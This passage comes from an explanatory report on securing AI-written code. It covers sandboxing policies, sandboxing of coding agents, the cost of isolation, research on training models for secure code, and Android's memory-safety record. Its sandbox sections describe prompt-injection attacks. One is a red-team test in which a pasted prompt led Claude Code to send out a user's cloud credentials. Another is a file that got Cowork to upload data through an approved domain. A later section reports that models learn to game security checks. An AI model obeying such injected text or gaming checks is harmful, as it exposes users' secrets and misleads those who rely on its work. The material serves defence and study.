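Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has a written policy on when code needs a sandbox. According to Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, the project added it in 2019. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* lets code have at most two of the following properties:

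- It handles untrustworthy inputs, which covers nearly any complex data from the internet.
- Its language lacks memory safety, as C and C++ do.
- It runs with high privilege, for instance with all the rights of the person using the computer.

The messaging app's parser handled untrusted images, was written in a memory-unsafe language, and ran in the main process without a sandbox. Chrome's security team would generally refuse to approve code that combines all three. The developers could rewrite the parser in a memory-safe language or move it into a sandbox. They could also accept only images that provably come from a trusted company, but that would be useless in a messaging app.

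Chromium's example is the PNG image format, whose C implementation has had memory-corruption bugs. A process with few privileges decodes the file into a plain grid of pixels, and the privileged process reads only the grid. The grid is simple enough that a parser for it is likely to be correct. On Android, where starting a new process is particularly resource-intensive, Chromium recommends decoding tricky formats in Java instead. Under this policy, developers can therefore use either a safe language or a sandbox, whichever takes fewer resources.

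Like a type check, the rule applies equally to code written by a model and code written by a person. It also lets a project use C code that nobody has verified, which suits a team that receives more generated code than it can review. But the rule mainly addresses memory safety and would not catch SQL injection. Chromium also admits that some existing code breaks the rule. For example, the networking process on Windows is written in C++ and handles a lot of untrustworthy data, but it does not run in a sandbox by default.

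### Sandboxing the agent while it works

A sandbox around the finished app protects the people who use it. The coding agent needs separate limits, because it runs commands on the developer's machine while it writes the code. It may delete the wrong folder or install a malicious package. It may also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or file, which is known as prompt injection. These limits protect the developer but don't improve the code. If an agent writes the faulty image parser inside a sandbox, the app still ships with the overflow.

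OpenAI and Anthropic both build such limits into their coding tools, but with different defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands that its Codex agent runs on a developer's machine have no network access and can write only to the current workspace, unless the user allows more. In the cloud version, the container can use the network while it installs software, then goes offline by default. The system removes any configured secrets before the agent starts. OpenAI requires its own staff to use the sandbox, permits connections to expected destinations and asks for approval of unfamiliar ones.

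Anthropic's Claude Code has a sandbox too, but as of October 2026 it was off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation. Once a user turns it on, commands can write to the working folder and a temporary folder. They can read most files on the computer, including those that hold passwords and keys, unless the user excludes them. Network traffic goes through a proxy, a program that checks each destination against a list of approved domains, which starts empty.

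These limits cover only the shell commands Claude runs. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, and some helper programs run with the user's full access. IronClaw, another agent system, has a similar gap. It runs tools in WebAssembly with access only to the workspace and approved web addresses, but tools it reaches through a separate server run outside this sandbox. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that a sandbox is effective only if it covers every relevant effect.

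A sandbox needs to limit both file and network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent under an attacker's influence could send out the developer's keys if only its file access were limited, or tamper with the system to regain network access if only the network were limited.

Claude Code originally relied on asking users to approve each risky step. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Sandboxing reduced requests by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, because commands inside the sandbox can run without approval.

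The same post contains the best evidence that training an agent to resist attacks is not enough. In a test in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt included ordinary set-up steps, along with an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey, so the model's defences against injected text had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack. The test used one prompt in an internal exercise, so its 96% success rate is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed in general. But any agent that follows its user's instructions would be vulnerable for the same reason.

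*SideKernel* (2026) says that most users of coding agents run no sandbox, though it describes its evidence as anecdotal. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents and found the most serious sandboxing effort in Codex. OpenCode, another large system in the study, had permission policies but no sandbox enforced by the operating system.

### What isolation costs

Narayan and colleagues measured the cost of isolating several C libraries, mostly in Firefox:

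| Isolated code | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Six media and decompression libraries in Firefox | Software-based fault isolation | Pages load 3% slower, peak memory up 25% |
| The same six libraries | Separate processes | Pages load 13% slower, peak memory up 18% |
| Font library in Firefox | WebAssembly | 85% overhead in the library, font rendering 50% slower |
| Text-formatting module in the Apache web server | Software-based fault isolation | 27% fewer requests per second |

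Most JPEG images took 23–32% longer to decode with fault isolation, and up to 41% longer in a separate process. Heavily compressed images slowed the most, by roughly 80% and 140% respectively, but this added less than 1.5 milliseconds. The font library's 85% overhead also went unnoticed in practice, because most of a page's loading time is spent on the network and large media files. The Apache result is more concerning, since a busy site would need more servers to compensate. Process isolation also needed careful tuning, and a simple, untuned version made pages load 167% slower.

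Confining a whole JavaScript engine adds more overhead, which Sharma and colleagues measured at 24–25% on two standard browser benchmarks. That is a lot for a browser, because browser makers compete on speed, but the existing alternative slows JavaScript more. Apple's Lockdown Mode, for instance, turns off the part of the engine that generates machine code, and in Firefox that part makes JavaScript 3.5 to 7 times faster.

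For containers and virtual machines, start-up time often matters more than running speed. Agache and colleagues report that Firecracker starts running an application in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which presents a competing product, reports that starting a container took 2.4 seconds with Firecracker, compared with 0.57 seconds with Docker and 0.68 with gVisor. The two Firecracker figures measure different things, and both come from interested parties. Either delay would be trivial for a coding agent that works for an hour, but two seconds would be far too long for a function that has to start anew for each visitor.

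Sandboxing can take modest engineering work if the tools are good. With RLBox, isolating a library took a little over two days on average and about 180 lines of code. The hardest part was writing checks on the data the library returns, because this requires knowing what valid data looks like.

Isolation also interferes with other software. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, first ran entirely inside a virtual machine, and any failure during start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic later moved the agent outside, so that only the code it executes still runs inside. Corporate customers also complained that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

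### Wide permissions and trusted programs

People are tempted to loosen a sandbox's limits when those limits are inconvenient. Docker and most database clients do not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and the documented remedy is to run those commands outside it, with the user's full access. Anthropic also warns that approving a broad domain such as github.com can let an attacker send data out.

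Even a short list of approved domains can allow too much. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers, so its list included them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload other files from that folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the uploads because their destination was approved. Anthropic now checks each request's account as well as its destination. Anthropic notes that the established components, such as gVisor and the virtual machine software, had been dependable, while the proxy it had written itself failed.

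A sandbox cannot block access to data that the program needs to do its job. Any sandbox around the user lookup must let it query the users table and answer visitors, so the injected `OR` would still return every row, even with tighter limits on files or connections.

An image parser is easy to sandbox because it needs so little, which is partly why Narayan and colleagues chose media libraries. They think sandboxing a JavaScript engine would be largely ineffective, because an attacker who controls the engine already controls the web application running on it. Mohabi stops the attacker from moving from the engine into the rest of the browser, but it does not restrict what the engine can read, so their objection still holds. To keep other sites' secrets out of the engine's reach, Mohabi relies on the browser to run each site in its own process.

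A possible remedy is information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go. *Flowsh* (2026) adds it to a sandboxed command line for AI agents. An information-flow rule could let a program read customer records and use the internet, but forbid it to send the records out. The user lookup would need a finer rule stating which visitor may receive which record. Someone would have to work that out for each application, and this takes the same knowledge that a programmer needs to write the missing authorisation check.

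## The case for training the model to write secure code

A programmer who knows that only patients and their doctors may read a medical record can write the authorisation check in any language, without expressing the rule as a type or a permission. Advocates of security training want models to do the same. If a model wrote secure code by default, its users would benefit without adopting a new language, library or sandbox.

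### One model, many projects

Safe languages and libraries protect only the projects that adopt them. Google's `TrustedSqlString` doesn't protect a small Python website whose owner has never heard of it. A well-trained model would write the placeholder version of the user lookup for that website too, and would do the same in Java or PHP. Users seldom ask for secure code, and with such a model they wouldn't have to.

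Training also looks better across many small programs than within one large program. In the earlier example, a program with 500 queries still had a 39% chance of containing an injection flaw after the error rate was cut from 1% to 0.1%. Suppose people use a model to build a million small applications with five queries each. At an error rate of 1%, about 49,000 of them would contain an injection flaw (1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%), compared with only about 5,000 at 0.1%.

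In principle, training can also help prevent flaws that a programming language does not rule out. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a function that generates an RSA encryption key. The insecure version requests a 1,024-bit key, and the secure version requests 2,048 bits, the recommended minimum. A compiler for a memory-safe language accepts either. A training task could also test for missing authorisation by logging in as one patient and requesting another's record. The correct rule differs between applications, but a model trained on many such tasks might learn to add the check routinely.

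*AuraForge* (2026), which describes a set of training tasks for coding agents, argues that agents must learn security because they write more code than people can review. This is a good argument against relying on human review but a weaker one against compilers, which can check any amount of code. Training only makes secure code more likely, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no formal guarantee. How much training helps depends on how the model is shown which code is secure. Researchers first used corrected code from public projects, then static analysers and other models, and most recently tests that attack the code.

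### Learning from corrected code, 2023–2024

The methods from before 2025 are no longer current, but later work builds on them and still uses them for comparison. *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduced SVEN, which makes a model more likely to write secure code without changing its weights. A language model computes a set of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) in a text and uses them to predict later tokens. SVEN places a short series of learned numbers, called a prefix, before the prompt, where it influences the model's predictions as earlier text would. The prefix adds about 0.1% to the model's parameters. Unlike constraints applied during decoding, it doesn't block any tokens.

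He and Vechev used 803 pairs of functions, each showing the code before and after a programmer fixed a vulnerability. They trained two prefixes together, one for secure code and one for vulnerable code, by minimising a sum of three terms:

L = L_LM + w_CT · L_CT + w_KL · L_KL

L_LM and L_CT apply only to the parts of the code that the fix changed, such as the placeholder and the bound parameter in a corrected user lookup. L_LM falls as each prefix makes its own version of the code more likely, and L_CT falls as the opposite prefix makes that version less likely. L_KL applies to the unchanged parts and grows as the predictions drift from the original model's, so minimizing it helps preserve the model's general programming ability. The weights w_CT and w_KL set the balance between security and working code.

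For CodeGen, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, the safety rate (the share of outputs with no tested vulnerability) rose from 59.1% to 92.3% across nine bug classes. The rate reached nearly 100% for SQL injection but fell by about 11% in one of the two use-after-free tasks. The model's first-attempt success on the HumanEval programming problems fell from 14.0% to 11.7%. Adding a comment that the following code was secure, instead of the prefix, made no difference.

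A year later, He and colleagues presented SafeCoder, which adds security to instruction tuning, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow requests. SafeCoder uses one loss for secure code and another for vulnerable code:

L_sec = −Σ log P(oₜ)  L_vul = −Σ log(1 − P(oₜ))

Here P(oₜ) is the probability that the model assigns to token oₜ, given the request and the code so far. Both sums include only the tokens that differ between the two versions. In the RSA example, the first loss rewards the model for writing 2,048 and the second penalises it for writing 1,024. He and colleagues mixed these examples with ordinary instruction data so that the model would keep its other skills.

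Suitable training examples were scarce. A keyword search of 145 million GitHub commits (recorded changes to code) found 150,000 that might fix a vulnerability. The static analyser CodeQL could process about 25,000 of these and confirmed 1,211 fixes, of which 465 remained after cleaning and rebalancing. Training on these fixes and SVEN's data raised the safety rates of six small models to about 90%, compared with 59–70% after ordinary tuning. But CodeQL also graded the results, so a flaw it cannot detect could have passed as secure in both training and testing.

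*ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) addressed the shortage by having the model under training produce its own examples. A second model wrote programming tasks likely to provoke a particular flaw, at a cost of about $5 per bug class. The model under training attempted the tasks, a static analyser flagged its vulnerable answers, and the model repaired them using the analyser's findings. It could often fix mistakes it had just made, which suggests that it had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it by default.

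ProSec then uses preference training, which makes the repaired answer more likely relative to the flawed one. A second set of pairs, based on ordinary tasks, trains the model to prefer the normal answer over the security repair. Without these pairs, the model might clean text as if for a web page, even in programs that only print to a screen.

ProSec training cut the share of vulnerable outputs from CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 52.0% to 26.0%. Xu and colleagues also tested an alternative that needs no training, in which the analyser sends flawed code back to the model for repair. With Phi-3 mini, another small model, this loop needed up to five repairs to come close to ProSec (26.3% vulnerable, against 25.0%), but with up to ten it reached 19.4%. They count the extra time against the loop, which makes sense for a tool that completes code as a programmer types. A coding agent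 that works for an hour has time for ten repairs, so the loop would be the better choice there.

The tests of all three methods measured security on one set of tasks and whether the code works on another, so good scores on both do not show that the secure answers work.

### How SecCoderX scores an answer

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (February 2026) presents SecCoderX, a method that tries to improve security without breaking the code. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The hard part is designing the score. If it measured only security, an empty file would be a perfect answer because it has no vulnerabilities.

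SecCoderX first creates training tasks from real vulnerable code in public datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes other software in which similar code might occur, then writes a programming task that invites the same flaw without mentioning it. One C function that reads a directory setting led to tasks in three other languages: a Python function that creates a folder for build results, a Java method that checks a deployment folder, and a JavaScript module that looks for audio plug-ins. All three invite the mistake of following a file link to a location the program should not access. The full set has 24,000 tasks, covering 24 CWEs and five languages.

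The second step is to train a reward model to judge whether an answer is vulnerable. Static analysers would be too slow for this, cover only a fixed list of flaws, and often need code that compiles. SecCoderX trains an 8-billion-parameter reward model first on analyses written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then on labelled code, with a reward for each correct verdict. It also gives the reward model the CWE that the task was meant to provoke, so the model has to check for only one type of flaw.

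In the third step, the model under training writes ten answers to each task. The training algorithm compares each answer's score with the others in the group and makes the better ones more likely. The score is:

r = r_fmt + r_vul + r_len + r_vul · r_len · (1 + r_ast)

- r_fmt is 1 if the answer has the required format and 0 otherwise.
- r_vul is 2 if the judge finds the code secure and 0 otherwise.
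- r_len compares the number of lines with a reference answer, which the same model wrote before security training. It is 1 if the new answer is between 30% shorter and 50% longer, −0.5 if it is 30–50% shorter, and −2 outside that range.
- r_ast runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the reference answer's syntax tree reappears in the new answer. A syntax tree represents the grammatical structure of code, and this comparison ignores the names of variables and functions.

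The product at the end ties security to the other terms. For correctly formatted answers, the formula gives these totals:

| Answer | r_vul | r_len | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, judged secure | 2 | −2 | −3 |
| Similar in length to the reference, judged insecure | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Similar in length to the reference, judged secure | 2 | 1 | 6 to 8 |

An empty answer therefore scores worse than an insecure one, and the model scores best by making a small repair to the original code. But SecCoderX never runs the code during training, so an answer with the right length and structure can get full marks even if its logic is wrong. The reference answer may also be faulty.

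### What the training achieved

To measure security and function together, the researchers report the Effective Safety Rate (ESR), a measure taken from the benchmark CWEval:

ESR = (1/N) · Σ fᵢ · sᵢ

N is the number of test tasks. For each task i, sᵢ is 1 if the code shows none of the tested vulnerabilities and 0 if it shows any, while fᵢ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the code works. Suppose half of a model's answers are secure and half work perfectly. The ESR is 50% if the secure answers are also the ones that work and 0% if they are the ones that don't, although the average security and functionality scores are the same in both cases.

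The table below shows the main results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. CyberSecEval is a second benchmark, and the last column gives the average ESR across both.

| Security training | Safety rate, CyberSecEval | Functionality, CyberSecEval | Average ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 54.3% | 32.5% |
| SafeCoder | 67.9% | 39.4% | 20.2% |
| ProSec | 69.3% | 25.7% | 20.5% |
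| SecCoderX | 69.4% | 56.5% | 35.8% |

ProSec and SecCoderX made the model about equally safe on CyberSecEval, but the model's code worked less than half as well after ProSec. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ProSec, which depends on examples from the model being trained, because this test reused examples from CodeLlama. But ProSec also lowered the average ESR on CodeLlama, from 20.0% to 11.6%.

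SecCoderX's reported improvement of about 10% is relative. The average ESR rose by 3.4 percentage points, from 32.5% to a still low 35.8%. Most of the gain came from CyberSecEval, where the ESR rose by 5.3 points. This benchmark has no functional tests, so Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the code did the task. On CWEval, which runs tests, the gain was 1.4 points. CodeLlama's ESR on CWEval fell slightly, from 19.0% to 18.1%, though its average rose.

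The score may also include parts that don't help. Removing either the security term or the length term lowered the average ESR by more than two points, but removing the syntax-tree term raised it by half a point, even though less of the code worked. The formula's more complex parts may therefore matter less than its basic rule against very short answers.

The judge's mistakes are a bigger concern. Its precision averaged 59% across four test sets, so about four in ten pieces of code it flagged were labeled as not vulnerable. It caught 81% of the vulnerable code. GPT-4.1 had almost the same precision, so using a larger judge might not help much. Random errors can largely cancel out over thousands of answers, but if the judge consistently flags a harmless pattern, the model will learn to avoid it.

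A security improvement can be modest, as in one of the researchers' own examples, where the task is to write a C function that adds a slash to the end of a string. Before training, the model reserved enough memory for the result, then used two copying functions that do not check the size of the destination. This code would overflow only if another part of the program lengthened the string after the memory was reserved and before the string was copied. After training, the model measured the string once and copied exactly that many bytes. The new version is more robust, but few attackers could have exploited the old one.

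In another example, the judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. It flags a function that can write outside an array, but its explanation is that the write happens before the bounds check. The check actually comes first but does not cover negative indices. The final stage of the judge's training rewarded only correct verdicts, so that stage could not correct this kind of reasoning.

### Scoring tokens and unfinished programs

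SecCoderX gives each program a single score, which does not show which line earned it. In the user lookup, a handful of tokens make the difference between a safe query and a vulnerable one. Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, therefore score each token. Their method, SRCode, uses a larger "teacher" model to pick out the set T of tokens that implement a security measure. The reward for token t in a program of length L is:

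r(t) = r_orig(t) + r⁺(t) + r⁻(t)

The first term comes from an ordinary reward model. The second is a fixed bonus α if t belongs to T, and zero otherwise. In the safe lookup, the placeholder and the bound parameter would receive this bonus. The third term is zero if the teacher finds no vulnerability. Otherwise, the teacher sets a total penalty based on the number and severity of the vulnerabilities, and each token receives an equal share, r_global/L.

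Before this stage, the model practises finding and repairing flaws in real code. Quan and colleagues then measured the secure-and-functional rate, the share of outputs that both work and show none of the vulnerabilities tested for. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on CWEval, the rate rose from 28.9% to 38.5% in C and C++ and from 45.0% to 54.2% in Python.

Reinforcement learning improved the C and C++ result only when it used token-level rewards. The result was 32.7% after the practice stage alone. Adding ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 30.8%, while token-level rewards raised it to 38.5%. CWEval is small, so the two-point drop may reflect only one or two tasks, but the larger rise suggests that precise feedback is valuable. SRCode still depends on the teacher's knowledge of security, and Quan and colleagues tested it mainly on C and C++.

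*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) addresses a different problem. A weak model that fails every test can't learn from a score based on passing tests. The paper's score is 0.6 times a functional score plus 0.4 times a security score from Bandit, a static analyser for Python. The functional score gives partial credit of 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error, 0.6 for printing anything, and more for each test passed.

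In a pilot with a 1.3-billion-parameter model and 20 competition-style problems, the share of programs with valid syntax rose from 45% to 60%, and one program passed at least one test. Bandit found no problems in any output, with or without reinforcement learning, so the pilot shows no security gain. Because the formula adds its two parts, a program that cannot run still scores 0.4 if it triggers no warnings. SecCoderX avoids this problem by multiplying its security and length terms.

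### Rewards from running the code

Later in 2026, researchers moved from single functions to coding agents that change existing projects, and from judging code to running it. *SecureVibe* (2026) gives an agent's change to a project, known as a patch, one of these rewards:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No patch | −1 |
| Patch that the system cannot apply | −0.75 |
| Patch that fails both the functional and the security tests | −0.5 |
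| Patch that passes only the functional tests | 0.5 |
| Patch that passes both | 1 |

The agent attempts each task several times, and training compares the attempts. A working but insecure patch does well if the other attempts fail, but badly if another attempt both works and is secure. Like Sijwali and Saha's partial credit, this lets an agent improve before it can solve the whole task. Here, however, the agent can meet the security requirement only by writing code that withstands the tests.

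These tests take effort to write, which limits how many bug classes training can cover. AuraForge automates the work by turning fixes for real vulnerabilities into tasks with tests that attack the agent's code. It has produced 679 tasks in three languages, covering 177 CWE categories compared with SecCoderX's 24, though it averages fewer than four tasks per category. According to *AuraForge*, its tests catch as many vulnerabilities as human-written ones and raise 83% fewer false alarms. Training on them also improved security and function more than training on human-written tests did.

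A model can still game the score when its code is run. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) shows that measured security can improve during reinforcement learning without a matching improvement on tests the model has not seen. The model gets better at passing the security check, which is not quite the same as writing secure code. The same can happen without training when an agent repeatedly repairs its code in response to a checker, so tools in the environment can have this problem too if they only look for signs of a flaw.

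The proposed remedy, FALCON, bases its feedback on counterexamples, which are concrete cases where the code fails. This improved results on unseen tests, both alone and combined with static analysis or a learned judge. A working attack is much stronger evidence of a flaw than a judge's opinion, but as with any test, failing to find an attack is weak evidence that the code is secure.

### Flaws that training did not cover

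The broadest claim for training is that it can handle flaws that nobody has written a rule for. This requires a model to apply what it learned about some bug classes to others. The early evidence was mixed. SVEN raised the safety rate from 53.4% to 77.1% on four bug classes outside its training data, with large gains on tasks involving passwords written into the source code. On 13 others, the rate rose only from 49.1% to 57.3%. SafeCoder did worse. Of the four models that He and colleagues tested on unfamiliar bug classes, one improved by about ten points, two barely changed and one fell by four.

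*SecPI* (2026) reports more promising results from training reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, to include a structured security analysis without being asked. With this training, QwQ 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, wrote code that was both secure and functional 62.2% of the time on the CWEval benchmark, up from 48.2%. On BaxBench, another benchmark, the rate rose only from 18.2% to 22.0%. In a separate test, after training only on injection flaws, the model wrote secure, working code 9.9% more often on tasks where memory-safety flaws are likely.

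A habit of reasoning would plausibly carry over better than a memorised fix. Knowing to use a placeholder in an SQL query doesn't help with a buffer in C, but asking what an attacker could put into it helps with both. Injection and memory flaws are also related, since both come from risky operations. Missing authorisation is less closely related, because the model has to work out who should have access. Transfer from injection to memory safety is therefore only weak evidence that training will cover the flaws that types cannot express.

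### From small models to frontier models

These experiments used open models, mostly with seven billion parameters or fewer. Commercial coding agents use much more capable ones. In the SecCoderX tests, a larger model helped more than security training did. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with SecCoderX had an average ESR of 35.8%, compared with 41.8% for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder without that training and 55.0% for GPT-4.1, which newer models have since overtaken.

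The larger models' advantage was mostly in writing code that works, though. GPT-4.1's average safety rate was 59.2%, about five points above the small trained model's 54.0%, while its functionality score was almost 25 points higher. General progress in AI may therefore improve function faster than security, in which case even much stronger models would still benefit from security training.

Frontier laboratories are best placed to do this training because they control their models' weights. Google's training of Gemini on its internal libraries is one disclosed example. Unlike the methods above, it teaches the model to use an environment that Google has already made safer, so any benefit depends partly on those libraries.

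Frontier models also appear able to write more secure code than they do by default. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote secure, working code more often when a prompt named the weaknesses under test. The small models used for ProSec likewise repaired their own mistakes. Security training would have to get such a model to apply what it has already learned when nobody has told it which flaw to look for, but would not have to teach it many new facts.

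## What migrations to memory-safe languages have shown

The evidence for security training comes almost entirely from benchmarks, but memory-safe languages have a record in real products. The most detailed record is for Android.

### Android, 2019–2025

Around 2019, Android's developers began moving new work to memory-safe languages, while leaving most of the old C and C++ in place. Memory-safety flaws then became much rarer in Android's security bulletins:

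| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% |
| 2025 | – | below 20% |

The counts for 2019 and 2022 come from Google (2022), and the 2024 figures come from *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (Google, 2024). The 2025 share comes from *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

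The counts are better evidence than the shares, because a share also falls when other flaws become more common. The table's figures imply that this happened between 2019 and 2022, when other flaws roughly doubled from about 70 to about 150 a year. But the number of memory-safety flaws also fell, by 62% over the same period and by 84% from 2019 to 2024, despite a slight rise in 2023.

Memory-safety flaws are the most dangerous. In 2022 they made up 36% of Android's vulnerabilities but 86% of the critical ones and 89% of those that attackers could exploit remotely. Google explains that a flaw in a permission check usually exposes one kind of information, whereas an attacker who runs code inside a process gets everything that process can reach.

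Rust can explain only a small part of the early decline. Android has supported Rust only since version 12, and Rust made up just 21% of the new native code (C, C++ and Rust) in Android 13, released in 2022. Most of the new memory-safe code was in Java or Kotlin. At least up to 2022, the record is therefore evidence for memory-safe languages in general.

Google acknowledges that Android's migration was not a controlled experiment. During the same years, Google also introduced a hardened memory allocator and new bug detectors, and did more fuzzing (running programs on many generated inputs to make them fail). Google argues that these measures cannot explain the whole change, since other projects adopted them without a similar shift. This is reasonable, though those projects may have differed from Android in other ways.

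The monthly totals for 2026 don't show whether the decline has continued, because they vary widely and include every kind of flaw. Arghire (2026) reported 25 fixes in *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*, and a month later Abdullahi (2026) reported 216 in *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities*. Media code certainly remains a problem. The Hacker News' *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE* (2026) describes a December update with 85 fixes, including one for a video-decoder flaw that could let an attacker run code without any action by the user.

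### Why the old code could stay

Most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. Google models this as exponential decay. If a flaw survives for λ years on average before someone finds and fixes it, the density of remaining flaws in code of age t is

d(t) = d₀ · e^(−t/λ)

where d₀ is the density in new code. With the lifetimes observed in Android and Chromium, λ is about 2.5 years, so five-year-old code has e² ≈ 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. Lifetimes from a 2022 study of open-source software by Alexopoulos and colleagues give a ratio of 3.4.

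On this model, new code is the main source of memory-safety flaws, so writing it in a safe language is more effective than rewriting old code, which removes few flaws for the effort. Google simulated a codebase that doubles in size every six years while its developers take ten years to switch new work to safe languages. By the end of the simulation, memory-safety flaws had fallen sharply even though the amount of unsafe code had grown. Android has kept its old code. According to an undated page by the Android Open Source Project, C, C++ and assembly make up over 70% of the platform.

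A rough check suggests that decay explains only part of the decline. If Android had stopped adding C and C++ in 2019, the formula would predict 223 × e⁻² ≈ 30 memory-safety flaws in 2024, close to the 36 that Google projected. But Google's own developers were still adding more C++ than Rust until 2023, so the real decline was steeper than the model can easily explain. Google also found that Android did better than its simulation, and suggests that its efforts to make the old code safer may have helped. Those efforts probably account for some of the decline that is usually credited to the new languages.

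Another weakness of the model is that it relies on flaws people have found. Flaws still hidden in old code do not count towards the average lifetime, and AI tools are now finding some of them. LinuxTeck's *Why Linux Kernel Developers Are Turning to Rust Now* (2026) describes three sets of flaws in the Linux kernel that AI-assisted audits exposed within about two weeks. All three affected versions as far back as 4.14, from 2017, and could let an ordinary user gain elevated privileges. According to a researcher's post quoted in Intruder's *CVE-2026-43502* (2026), another kernel flaw dated from February 2018 and was still there in May 2026.

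A handful of old flaws is consistent with the model. If flaws last 2.5 years on average, about 4% should survive for eight years, which could be many in a program as large as the kernel. But if AI audits keep finding old flaws at a high rate, the case for leaving old code alone weakens, especially for code that handles untrusted data. Chromium has already replaced its parsers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions.

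### The overflow in CrabbyAVIF

In 2025, Google nearly shipped its first memory-safety vulnerability in Android's Rust code. The flaw was in CrabbyAVIF, an AVIF image decoder. In a section of unsafe Rust, the decoder could write past the end of a block of memory, much like the C image parser in the messaging app. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the flaw had a severity of 8.1 out of 10 and could have let an attacker run code remotely.

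Android's memory allocator, Scudo, prevented that. An allocator hands out blocks of memory to a program, and Scudo surrounds the larger ones with guard pages, which are stretches of memory the program may not touch. When the decoder wrote past the end of its block, it hit the guard page and crashed before it could overwrite anything useful. According to Vander Stoep, this made the flaw unexploitable every time.

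The crash also helped Google find the flaw, but the investigation was slowed by a crash report that did not clearly show an overflow was the cause. Google fixed both the decoder and the crash report before the bug reached any public release. It still gave the flaw a standard public vulnerability identifier, CVE-2025-48530, so that the patch would get priority.

Scudo, a defence that operates while the program runs, caught a bug that the language had not prevented. It is the default allocator on Google's Pixel phones and many others, but Google does not yet require phone makers to use it. On a phone with a different allocator, the same bug might have been exploitable.

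### One flaw in five million lines

Android contains roughly 5 million lines of Rust. Vander Stoep estimates that this code has 0.2 vulnerabilities per million lines, counting the CrabbyAVIF flaw, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. Google describes this as a more than thousandfold reduction.

One flaw is too few to estimate the rate precisely. If flaws occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the 95% interval for the expected number is 0.025 to 5.57. At the lower end, the chance of seeing at least one flaw would be 2.5%, and at the upper end, the chance of seeing one or none would be 2.5%. Dividing by 5 million lines gives a density of about 0.005 to 1.1 flaws per million lines. Even 1.1 is about 900 times lower than 1,000, so chance alone cannot explain the difference.

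The comparison has other problems that the interval does not capture, one of which is that flaws in the Rust code have had little time to surface. Android had about 1.5 million lines of Rust in late 2022, so most of its Rust was less than three years old when Google made the estimate. If Android added the rest evenly and flaws in Rust also take 2.5 years on average to surface, only about half of them would have surfaced by late 2025. Allowing for this would double the top of the interval to 2.2.

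The figure for C and C++ also looks high. In 2022, Google reported more than one flaw per thousand lines in "many" components, such as media, Bluetooth and NFC. These components handle data from outside the phone, so they attract attackers and researchers. Since most of Android's code was still memory-unsafe in 2024, the platform very probably has more than 5 million lines of C and C++. At that density, it would have over 5,000 flaws. Yet even if Google had fixed 223 in every year from 2019 to 2024, the total would be only 1,338. The bulletins leave out less serious flaws, and many others may date from before 2019, but the density in a typical part of the platform is probably lower than 1,000 per million lines.

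Even if the C and C++ figure were ten times too high and Rust's true density were 2.2, Rust would still have about 45 times fewer flaws per line. "A thousandfold" is far more precise than the data allow, but only much larger errors would eliminate the advantage.

The choice of what to write in Rust is harder to adjust for. A new component has no decades-old code to work around, and its developers may be unusually keen on the language. But Android also used Rust for difficult, low-level work. By 2022 its Rust code included the cryptographic key store, the ultra-wideband radio software and parts of the virtualisation system, all of which would otherwise have been written in C++.

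### The 4% in unsafe blocks

About 4% of Android's Rust code, or roughly 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. At the rate Google gives for C and C++, those lines would contain about 200 memory-safety flaws. Even at a tenth of that rate they would contain 20, but Google had found one.

Vander Stoep offers several likely reasons. An unsafe block leaves most of Rust's checks on, including those on ordinary references. Developers wrap unsafe code in safe abstractions, and reviewers examine it more carefully. The ultra-wideband software, for instance, had only two uses of `unsafe` in 2022, and Google spotted a possible race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of different threads, because it gave them extra attention.

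*Targeted Fuzzing for Unsafe Rust Code* (2025) cites surveys in which about half of Rust libraries contain unsafe code or depend on it. It also reports that every known memory-safety flaw since Rust's first stable release involved unsafe code. This strongly supports the compiler's guarantee, and it means that security reviewers can start with the unsafe code.

### Rollbacks and code review

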